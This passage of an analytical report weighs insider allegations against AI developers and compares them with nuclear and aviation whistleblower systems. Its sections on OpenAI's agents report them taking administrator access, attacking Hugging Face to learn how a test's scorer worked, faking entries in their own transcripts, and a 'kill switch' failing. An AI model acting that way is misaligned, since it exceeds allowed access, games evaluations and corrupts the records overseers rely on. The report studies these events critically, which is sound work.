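| The board approved the test later | Probable | Microsoft's word; the approval and its date would settle it |
| The board did nothing once it knew | Not established | Kokotajlo's account and Hilton's remark; the board's minutes are missing |
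| OpenAI advised against the test | Reported | The message that gave this advice |
| Altman knew and kept it from the directors | Not established | Accounts agree that he did not mention it, but what he knew at the time is unclear |
| How many users it affected | Disputed | Helen Toner told the Senate tens of thousands; Microsoft called the trial small |

The former insiders are only partly independent of one another. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Campbell all worked at OpenAI and joined the same amicus brief in 2025. Toner was a director at the time of the test, but she cited public reports when she told the Senate about it. McCauley knows first-hand how she found out, but whoever told her may also have been a source for the others. Microsoft is the one clearly independent source, since it had its own records and reason to stand by its first answer. Its admission established that the review was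 missing, and would have done so even if only one former employee had complained.

It is less certain whether the test broke a public commitment. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". It dated the board's processes to 2021 and said that Microsoft had applied them to GPT-4. By that description, Microsoft should probably have asked for a review before the Indian test. But Microsoft published the description about a year after the test, so the description was not yet a public promise in 2022. The companies might also argue that a small trial was not a deployment, although the board's later approval suggests that they thought the trial needed approval.

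Microsoft ran the test, so it was Microsoft that skipped the review. OpenAI's responsibility depends on what its staff knew beforehand and what its board members did afterwards, and the evidence is weakest on those two points.

### What access to records adds

Microsoft could settle the central question because it had the records. Outsiders rarely have such records, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI let three outsiders examine part of what happened when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who was on the staff of Redwood Research, reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

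METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They read, mostly with the help of AI, about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

With these records they could correct a common mistake in press accounts of the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had solved the tasks honestly. Press accounts had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but within hours of finding one another the agents had already worked out how to generate those. An employee who knew only that the agents had cheated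 could easily have repeated the simpler press version in good faith.

The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They started with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, and supplied about 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. With the additional transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely author.

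The fuller set changed the investigators' findings by showing that agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command or result when something else had happened. At least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent, contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents under investigation had thus altered some of the records made at the time, which are usually the best check on a witness.

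Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the data, and the same model ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no deliberate deception but doubted that they would have detected it. They also could not query the attack's main model, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away.

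OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove any non-public information from the public report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100, and it withheld details such as the size of the agents' budgets as intellectual property. The investigators said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but admitted that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

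A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI twice gave the investigators more data when they pointed out gaps. Platformer notes that the company was not required to publish this much detail.

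OpenAI's 37-page report covered a longer period. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that the report left out the exact prompt researchers had given the agents, and OpenAI did not answer her question about it. The outside investigators partly filled that gap by confirming that the instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw in the target software. But they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

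One claim in that report could be checked independently. OpenAI said it did not know until 20 July that its agents were responsible. Forlini reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face should have that message, which would be good evidence that the people who sent it did not know, although someone else at OpenAI might have.

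The inquiry did not cover the questions most relevant to adherence. The Decoder reports that METR thought a full investigation should examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

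Agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system on 26 June. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July, and the company paused several evaluations while it investigated. On 7 July it approved a restart, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The report omits who approved the restart and what evidence they had that the problem was under control. An employee who took part in that decision could answer both questions, and a record of the approval, if OpenAI kept one, would show whether the employee's account was right.

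## How past allegations have turned out

METR could correct the press accounts of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let METR's team read the logs. Outsiders rarely get that kind of access to check allegations against AI developers. Of the twelve insider allegations in the table below, the companies have conceded the central fact in five, dispute five, and have not directly answered two.

To qualify for the table, an allegation must have become public after the start of 2023 and come from an insider or from a document that only insiders had. It must also name an act, an omission or a text that a record could confirm or refute, and concern a safety step, a safety promise or employees' freedom to report problems. Several reports of the same claim count once. The table omits some qualifying allegations about OpenAI.

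These conditions exclude general warnings, such as Mrinank Sharma's, and forecasts, such as Jacob Coxon's. They also exclude claims by outsiders, such as one about the models that attacked Hugging Face, which Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*.

A claim counts as conceded if the company accepted its central fact, even if leaked documents had already proved that fact. It is disputed if the company contests the fact, its significance or the meaning of the promise. It is untested if nobody has produced a record and the company has not addressed the claim. Statuses are as of early December 2026.

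| Made public | Source | Claim | Commitment concerned | Company's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | OpenAI directors | Sam Altman misled them, including about safety approvals for GPT-4 | No public one; an internal review with Microsoft | Altman denied being dishonest | Disputed |
| May 2024 | Former OpenAI staff, with documents | Staff who would not promise silence could lose vested equity | No safety promise, but it discouraged reporting | Apologised and dropped the terms | Conceded |
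| May 2024 | Jan Leike and about six anonymous sources | OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised | The 20 percent pledge of July 2023 | The pledge covered safety work across the company | Disputed |
| June 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | A joint review, not yet a public promise | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Conceded |
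| Mid-2024 | Oliver Habryka, from agreements he had seen | Anthropic's agreements forbade staff to mention their nondisparagement clause | No safety promise, but it discouraged reporting | Let people disclose the clause | Conceded |
| July 2024 | Three anonymous sources | OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week | Preparedness Framework; pledge to the White House | The week was enough, though "squeezed" | Conceded on the schedule, disputed on quality |
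| September 2024 | William Saunders | Hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Pledge to the White House to protect model weights | No specific answer known | Untested |
| April 2025 | Eight anonymous sources | OpenAI gave testers days where they once had months | Preparedness Framework; a 2024 promise of more time | Automation had made testing faster | Disputed |
| August 2025 | Leaked rules | Meta let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children | None in its safety framework | Confirmed the document and removed the passages | Conceded |
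| February 2026 | Former Google employee, with documents | Google helped an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage | Google's AI Principles | It gave routine help to a very small customer | Disputed |
| February 2026 | Two former xAI employees | xAI had no working safety organisation | xAI's safety framework | Elon Musk said safety was everyone's job | Disputed |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | A "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue OpenAI agent | None named | A general statement about pauses and monitoring | Untested |

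### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Most readers would take that to mean the team would get the computing power. Leike, who was to lead the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

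In the body of the announcement, OpenAI put it a little differently, promising "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the team its main research bet but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". The pledge was therefore a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it bought later, and it was for a problem that several teams might work on.

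Leike left in May 2024, two days after Sutskever. Fortune (2024) quotes his statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". This is better evidence than his famous remark that safety had taken a back seat to products, because as the team's co-leader he would have known it first-hand. In the posts the press quoted, he did not say OpenAI had broken the 20 percent pledge.

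That allegation came four days later in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, which cites about six people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team received far less than 20 percent in the company's quarterly budgets, and that leaders routinely refused its requests for extra "flex" computing between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

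Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever voted against him. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. They all agreed that there was a shortage, but their disagreement about its timing suggests that they were not all repeating one story. It also weakens the idea that leaders were punishing Sutskever.

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. The source mentioned three possible schedules, which would have required very different amounts by May 2024, ten months later:

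| Schedule | Due by May 2024 |
|---|---|
| 20 percent each year for four years | About 17 units |
| 5 percent each year for four years | About 4 units |
| 1 or 2 percent a year at first, with most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 units |

If the team had received three units, it would have been far short under the first schedule, slightly short under the second and ahead under the third. All the sources said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. If so, that would break the promise under the first schedule, but not necessarily under the others.

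In its reply to the senators that July, OpenAI said the pledge covered safety work across the company. But its announcement does not support such a broad reading, because it described the team's work as additional to existing safety work on current models such as ChatGPT. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected other alignment teams to share the computing, but not that a routine safety test for ChatGPT would count toward the pledge.

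The deadline also became less clear. OpenAI told the senators it would keep the promise "over multiple years", BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports, while the announcement had said four. Altman repeated the commitment on X the next day, according to NDTV. In their letter, posted on the US Senate website, the senators had asked for the actual percentage if OpenAI was not providing 20 percent, but they did not get a figure.

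OpenAI gave the Superalignment team much less computing power than the public had been led to expect, and the company does not appear to have denied this. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge, because other teams may have done relevant work and the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI seems unlikely to have been saving most of the computing power for the team's fourth year, since it disbanded the team in the first. The quarterly budgets would show how much went to superintelligence alignment, whatever the work was called.

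### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, a Washington Post article republished in the Sun Journal reported that staff had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and three people said leaders had set the launch date before the tests began. OpenAI had also invited staff to a launch party. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

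OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. She said it had carried out extensive internal and external tests and had held back some audio and video features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". He added, "This (was) just not the best way to do it."

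He also revealed that the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The short review time may matter more than the week itself, because the group's review is one of the main checks on a hurried test.

OpenAI had a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier, already tested version. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that a bad test result would not have to delay the launch. A critic would say this proves that the launch date came first, while OpenAI could answer that keeping the date did no harm if a safe version was ready.

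The two sides agree about the schedule but disagree about whether the work was good enough. Nobody in the article cites a clause in the framework requiring a minimum number of days, and the staff who complained had expected the model to pass. A list of the planned tests showing which ones the team shortened or dropped would help much more than another employee's opinion that a week was too short.

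Held also said that OpenAI had committed to allow more time in future. That was a new promise, and the next allegation tests it.

### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators were getting only days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester called this "reckless". The evaluators were testing o3, which OpenAI had not yet released.

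The comparison with GPT-4 may not be quite fair. When OpenAI defended its record to Techopedia in June 2024, it said it had spent more than six months "aligning" GPT-4 before release, which could include training the model to behave better as well as testing it. Testing time had also fallen from months to days before 2025, since GPT-4o received only a week. Held's promise that testers would have longer than a week is a better standard for judging o3. If some of o3's testers had less than a week, as the newspaper's sources said, OpenAI did not keep that promise for them.

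Two of the complaints were more specific. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models that were fine-tuned (trained further on specialised data) for dangerous tasks. Such tests show what a determined misuser might get out of a model. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned a biological task that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve, but gave no such result for newer models.

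The other complaint was that testers often worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, instead of the version released to the public. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It could support this claim by running the same tests on both and publishing the differences.

OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable answer to concerns about testing time, because an automated test can do in an hour what once took a team weeks. But it does little to speed up laboratory work or experts' manual searches for flaws.

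OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. But the complaint was about OpenAI's own promise. The company may have run fine-tuning tests on newer models without publishing them, though that would be odd given its claim of openness.

On 15 April, four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, who had left the company's research staff, was happy with the update overall but complained that it had quietly dropped the promise to test fine-tuned models. As with Anthropic's pause, whether skipping such a test broke a commitment may therefore depend on whether it happened before the new version replaced the first.

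The second version promises careful testing, including of models that almost never refuse requests, but it sets no minimum number of days for testing. The allegation about testing time is probably true, but it is hard to show that OpenAI breached a commitment. A breach would be easier to show for the fine-tuning allegation, and the test records for o1 and o3-mini would settle it.

### Allegations about other developers

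Google's case, like the dispute over computing power, is mostly about what a promise covered. A former employee complained to the US securities regulator that Google's cloud staff had helped a customer improve how Google's Gemini model identified drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The customer's request came from an Israeli military email address in 2024. The complaint alleges that the customer worked for an Israeli military contractor, according to an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The Jerusalem Post notes that Google's AI Principles at the time ruled out using its AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

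Internal documents included with the complaint show that Google staff made suggestions and ran tests. Google does not deny that they helped. According to AllMind AI's *Google accused of aiding IDF aerial footage analysis*, Google answered that the customer spent very little on AI and received only standard guidance. The size of the account affects how much harm was likely, but the principles as quoted contain no exception for small customers. The complaint lacks direct proof of the former employee's claim that the footage came from Gaza.

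Another Google case is about retaliation. A Google DeepMind engineer has brought a legal claim in Britain, saying he lost his job after protesting against the company's work for the Israeli government. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that he had also emailed colleagues about Google's decision in 2025 to drop its promise on weapons and surveillance. Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies. That decision was already public, so the case is unlikely to reveal much about whether Google kept its promise.

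Two former xAI employees spoke to The Verge in February 2026. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes one of them as saying, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." Musk replied that safety is everyone's job, as MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reports. He defended having no separate safety department and cited his other companies as proof that one was unnecessary. He seems to accept part of the claim about how xAI was organised but reject the conclusion that it had no safety. "Zero safety" is probably an exaggeration, since a single safety test would disprove it. Neither side has said who at xAI ran the tests in its published framework, which would be more useful to know.

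Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers Devin Kim, an engineer who sued xAI that June. Kim says the company dismissed him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. His slides might list tests that xAI had not done. No court appears to have ruled on his claim.

There is less evidence about Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's concession was about contracts, and Coxon's claim that its staff barely check AI-written code remains untested. Meta's leaked rules dealt with chatbots and children. There is no well-documented case of an employee at either company naming a test that its safety framework required and that the company skipped. This may be because both companies kept their promises, or because fewer of their staff have spoken out.

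### Which kinds of claim did best

Claims about documents have held up best. OpenAI made concessions over its exit papers, Anthropic over its agreements and Meta over its chatbot rules, probably because a company gains little by denying a text that other people can read. Claims about events have also held up fairly well. Microsoft confirmed the test in India, and OpenAI confirmed GPT-4o's single week. Even in some disputed cases, the company has not denied the underlying event, such as the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power.

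No company has conceded a claim about motive or quality. OpenAI does not accept that it was reckless or that it failed at the process, and Altman does not accept that he deceived anyone. This is partly because such claims are harder to prove than claims about events. A calendar can show that a team had seven days, but a company is unlikely to accept any document as proof that seven days was reckless. Claims about motive or quality may be true just as often as claims about events, even though companies don't concede them.

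The table excludes forecasts, which are even harder to score. Twelve former employees warned in their amicus brief that OpenAI's nonprofit might lose control of the business, and a month later the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Either the forecast was wrong or the warning helped prevent the loss of control. Saunders told the Senate that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, a period that ends in September 2027. If it does not arrive by then, that will not prove him wrong, because he said only that it was plausible.

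None of the twelve allegations counts as refuted, but insiders have overstated some claims, in two cases by going beyond what they had seen. Sutskever came closest to withdrawing a claim when he admitted under oath that he did not know whether the GPT-4 Turbo review had taken place. Kokotajlo believed he had lost his equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, but the company apparently never carried out its threat to take it.

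### Why five out of twelve is not a reliability rate

Five of the twelve allegations, or 42 percent, have been confirmed, but that figure is a very poor measure of how often insiders tell the truth. If all seven unresolved allegations are true, the figure is 100 percent. Even if the twelve had been picked at random from a much larger number, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 72 percent because of chance alone.

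The twelve allegations are not a random sample. Reporters choose stories that matter and that they can support, and they drop many tips that turn out to be wrong. Published allegations are therefore probably more accurate than the average internal complaint. They are also more dramatic. Eight of the twelve concern OpenAI, which the press follows closely. Compilations make the bias worse. Fortune (2025) describes "The OpenAI Files" as questioning the company's commitment to safety, so it is unlikely to include insiders whose complaints came to nothing.

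Companies also hold most of the evidence. They can concede an allegation in a sentence, but to refute one they may have to publish test logs or security records. For example, OpenAI would have to describe its access controls to disprove Saunders's claim, and if the claim is true, it has little reason to publish a list of its old security flaws. An untested allegation is therefore not necessarily false.

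However, a company would usually want to release a document that disproved an accusation if releasing it did no harm. The lack of refutations is therefore slight evidence in the insiders' favour, especially for claims that a calendar or an email could disprove.

An allegation's status can also change quickly. Kokotajlo's claim about India was "disputed" when the New York Times first published it and became "conceded" after Microsoft's second statement. Company statements can need correcting too. In June 2024 OpenAI told Techopedia that it had released "all former employees" from nondisparagement, but in July it told the senators that mutual agreements were an exception.

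A few of these claims turned out to be right after a denial or months of silence, so a company's denial or a speaker's unhappiness is not enough reason to dismiss a claim.

In the companies' favour, none of the five concessions established that a developer had broken a public safety commitment. The exit papers and Anthropic's agreements broke no safety promise, Meta's framework did not cover romantic chats, Microsoft had not yet publicly promised the review it skipped, and OpenAI's framework set no minimum time for testing GPT-4o. The insiders were right about what happened, but the commitments were too narrow or too vague for this to count as a breach.

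OpenAI could have avoided both of its longest disputes by promising a specific amount of computing power to a named team each year and a minimum number of days for testing. Anthropic promised to evaluate its models every three months, which was precise enough for the company to tell when it had missed the deadline.

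## How nuclear and aviation regulators act on insiders' allegations

When an insider says that an AI developer skipped a safety step, the developer usually decides whether anyone else sees the records. A nuclear worker who makes the same claim about a power plant can get a government agency to check it and reply in writing. David Robinson urged AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. Both industries have handled some allegations well and others badly.

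### One allegation at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors and other users of radioactive material. Its staff follow the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) when, for example, a maintenance worker phones to say that colleagues at a reactor recorded a valve test they never did.

Any employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can take a worker's allegation by phone, and the agency sets no minimum standard of evidence for accepting it. The worker can't speak off the record, because the NRC acts officially on all the information it receives. If the worker wants to stay anonymous, the NRC employee notes the number on the caller ID and asks whether the agency may call it for more information. The NRC employee should send a written account to an allegation coordinator within five days.

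The NRC shares the worker's name only with staff who need it. It will normally neither confirm nor deny to the company that a particular person has come forward, and inspectors write their reports without mentioning the allegation. Staff must also explain the limits of this protection. A court order, an urgent safety problem or an investigation into wrongdoing can lead the agency to disclose the name.

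An Allegation Review Board normally meets within 30 days, or as soon as possible if the danger is urgent. It consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other official. An investigator and a lawyer should also attend if someone may have broken the rules deliberately. The board judges how much each concern matters for safety and chooses one or more ways to check it:

- **Inspection or technical review.** Inspectors could examine the valve and the test records.
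- **Investigation.** The NRC's Office of Investigations could question the people who signed the record, because a false entry may be deliberate wrongdoing.
- **A request to the plant owner.** The company would review the matter itself and report back in writing.
- **Referral.** Another agency would take over anything outside the NRC's authority.

The NRC prefers to involve the owner where it can, because the owner is responsible for safety and has the staff and documents. But the board should generally avoid this if it could expose the worker, compromise an investigation or let the managers the worker accused run the inquiry. The owner must describe how independent its reviewers were and justify the number of people they interviewed. NRC staff should then independently verify part of the owner's answer.

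POGO, a watchdog that monitors the US government, objected in 2009 to an earlier version of this policy, which told staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to the companies. POGO wanted staff to refer as few as possible. The current wording is more careful, but a company reviewing itself still has an interest in the result, so the NRC's own verification matters most. Similar verification would have helped in several of the AI disputes, where the public has only the company's account of an internal inquiry.

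The NRC should send the worker a letter within about 30 days restating the concerns, so that the worker can correct any misunderstanding. If the case stays open, the NRC should send an update at least every 180 days. Before closing it, staff must decide whether each concern is valid or record that they had too little information to decide. A final letter explains what they found. If the worker had the facts right but the NRC found no violation, the letter must acknowledge that the facts were right. The main exception is for security concerns that might reveal a weakness common to many plants. In those cases, the NRC gives the worker no details of its evaluation or conclusion.

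### How many allegations the NRC substantiates

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261 allegations, compared with 268 the year before. Each typically contains one to three concerns. Most came from plant employees, contractors, private citizens, anonymous callers, the companies themselves or the NRC's own staff. The companies reported 48 percent of the concerns about deliberate or careless rule-breaking, so these figures don't measure only whistleblowers' accuracy.

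| Type of licensee | Substantiated, 2023 | Substantiated, 2024 | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26% | 18% | About 22% |
| Users of nuclear materials, such as fuel factories and hospitals | 56% | 39% | About 47% |

The NRC sometimes calculates these shares from allegations and sometimes from concerns, so small differences between them mean little. Some workers supply too little detail for anyone to check, and others are right about an event that broke no rule, so the 2024 figures don't show that 82 percent of reactor allegations were false.

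The NRC's figures are a poor guide to how often AI insiders are right, because the NRC accepts complaints that a newspaper would drop. But they include unsubstantiated complaints, and no one has comparable figures for AI developers.

The NRC also publishes allegation counts for each plant and updates them every month. *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 21 allegations about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2024, three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. The drop could mean that conditions improved or that workers gave up on reporting, so the agency also needs to interview workers.

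Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated, or more serious, enforcement actions in 2025, but that total does not show how many began with an insider.

### Retaliation and "chilled" workplaces

If the plant demotes the maintenance worker a month after the call, the NRC treats the demotion as a separate question from whether anyone tested the valve. It can punish the company for retaliation, but a worker who wants the job or lost wages back must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The employer will learn the worker's name, because the NRC can't investigate the demotion without identifying the worker.

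The worker first has to give facts suggesting that they raised a protected concern, that the people responsible knew about it, that the employer then acted against them, and that the concern was at least part of the reason. In 2024, 41 percent of retaliation concerns at reactors met this test. The NRC then offers mediation. If the two sides settle, NRC lawyers check the agreement for terms that would illegally restrict the worker from reporting. OpenAI's old exit papers might well have failed this check.

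Few of these complaints end in a finding. By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concern from 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. In 83 percent of the closed cases that had passed the first test, the worker withdrew after the agency offered mediation or an investigation.

The NRC also expects companies to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", where employees can raise safety concerns with managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. When the agency concludes that a workplace has become "chilled", it typically sends the company a chilling-effect letter. The letter carries no fine, but the NRC makes it public and asks the company to explain how it will fix the problem.

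NRC inspectors can investigate a chilled workplace even if no individual proves retaliation. At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in 2024, they interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. The NRC substantiated none of the plant's six retaliation concerns from that year. It also issued no chilling-effect letters in 2024, so a plant without a letter could still have a chilled workplace.

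### Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. The NRC began reviewing the plant's operations department in late 2015, after receiving information from inspections and allegations. According to *Request for Final Action* (2017), TVA's Office of the Inspector General also received a complaint on 4 January 2016 and passed what it learned to the NRC.

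On 23 March 2016 the NRC sent TVA a chilling-effect letter, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016). The agency concluded that operators feared retaliation and did not believe managers were dealing with their concerns. It also worried that people outside the control room were improperly influencing the operators who ran the reactor, although it had not identified a serious safety violation. It asked TVA for an action plan within 30 days, an assessment by people independent of the department, and a way to measure whether the changes worked. It also asked TVA to tell the workforce about the letter.

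TVA acknowledged that the work environment was inconsistent with its values but was slow to change it. Lochbaum (2017), in *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, interpreted the inspector general's report as showing that TVA had still not restored a proper safety culture 13 months later. NRC inspectors also found an apparent violation of a 2009 order that had committed TVA to fixing similar earlier problems. In a 2017 settlement, the NRC and TVA agreed that this was a significant violation. The NRC imposed no fine in exchange for detailed corrective actions that also covered TVA's other nuclear plants.

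The agency was much less successful in two individual retaliation cases at TVA. In August 2020 the NRC (2020) announced a $606,942 penalty after concluding that TVA had retaliated against two former employees who had complained of a chilled workplace. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021) then decided three of the four alleged violations, and part of the fourth, in TVA's favour. According to Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*, written by TVA's lawyers, NRC staff withdrew what remained of the fourth, along with the fine, rather than continue the case.

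The warning about the control room led to further action. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes fine, issues violation notices over Watts Bar-1 incident* (2020) reports that the agency proposed more than $900,000 in penalties over a reactor startup in November 2015. Its investigation took almost three years, and it proposed the penalties five years after the startup, long enough for an AI developer to release many models.

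### Millstone

In the 1990s the NRC had binding rules and on-site inspectors but still failed to act on a problem at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, realised that workers were moving all of one reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. They had also started as soon as 65 hours after shutdown, when the rules required them to wait 250 hours.

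Galatis pressed the issue inside the company for about two years, then went to the NRC, and filed a public petition in 1995. The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known about the full transfers but had not acted on the conflict with the plant's licence. Galatis had compared an openly visible practice with what the company had promised.

*Time* put the story on its cover in March 1996, and all three Millstone reactors were soon out of service, one of them permanently. That May the NRC issued a policy on workers' freedom to raise concerns, and in October it ordered the company to have an independent monitor oversee how it handled workers' concerns. An NRC review the same year criticised the company's intolerance of dissent and the agency's own response. The NRC fined the company $2.1 million in 1997, and Northeast Utilities pleaded guilty to federal felony charges in 1999.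 The NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* page lists reports from 1999 onwards, which let outsiders see how the agency handles complaints.

Some of the NRC's safeguards may now weaken. E&E News' *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* describes staff proposals to inspect nuclear plants less often. The NRC is also combining licensing and inspection within each part of its business, which it expects to improve coordination. It says oversight will stay strong, but fewer visits would give inspectors fewer chances to check a worker's allegation.

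### Three channels in aviation

Aviation workers can use three channels, which do quite different jobs.

| Channel | What it does | Volume and results |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint under the AIR21 law, to the Department of Labor | Decides whether an employer retaliated; can order reinstatement and back pay | On the order of a hundred complaints a year; most end in dismissal, withdrawal or settlement |
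| Hotline and investigations of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Checks whether a company broke safety rules; can require changes or propose fines | 126 reports about Boeing in the first five months of 2024, against 11 in all of 2023 |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Collects confidential accounts of hazards and mistakes, then publishes warnings and lessons | More than 100,000 reports a year; it does not rule on whether any of them is true |

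AIR21 dates from 2000, and Congress explicitly extended it to aircraft manufacturers' employees in 2020. A worker has 90 days to complain, and the rules of proof are much the same as under California's SB 53. The Department of Labor sends the complaint to the FAA, which can investigate the safety problem separately.

Insiders can take years to win a retaliation case. Karlene Petitt, a Delta Air Lines pilot, gave managers a long safety report in early 2016, and the airline later sent her for a psychiatric evaluation. In December 2020 a Department of Labor judge ruled that the referral was retaliation.

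NASA's system, which began in 1976, is mainly for people to report their own mistakes and the hazards around them. Staff remove names before adding a report to the database. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake another way, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the person reported the mistake to NASA within ten days, made it inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

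Pilots and mechanics are therefore willing to admit things to NASA that investigators might not have found, but NASA can't use these reports to build a case against a company. A similar system for AI might collect reports of near misses from many developers, such as a monitor that someone forgot to switch on, but it could not establish that a particular company had broken its safety framework.

### Testing the aviation system on Boeing

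Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Employees have since made many allegations about the MAX and the larger 787. Some employees named specific parts and records, which investigators could look for.

| Insider | Allegation | What investigators or Boeing found |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Pierson, manager at the 737 factory, 2018 | Tired workers and schedule pressure were making the aircraft unsafe | Flight-control software was central to both crashes; whether a production fault contributed to the second is disputed |
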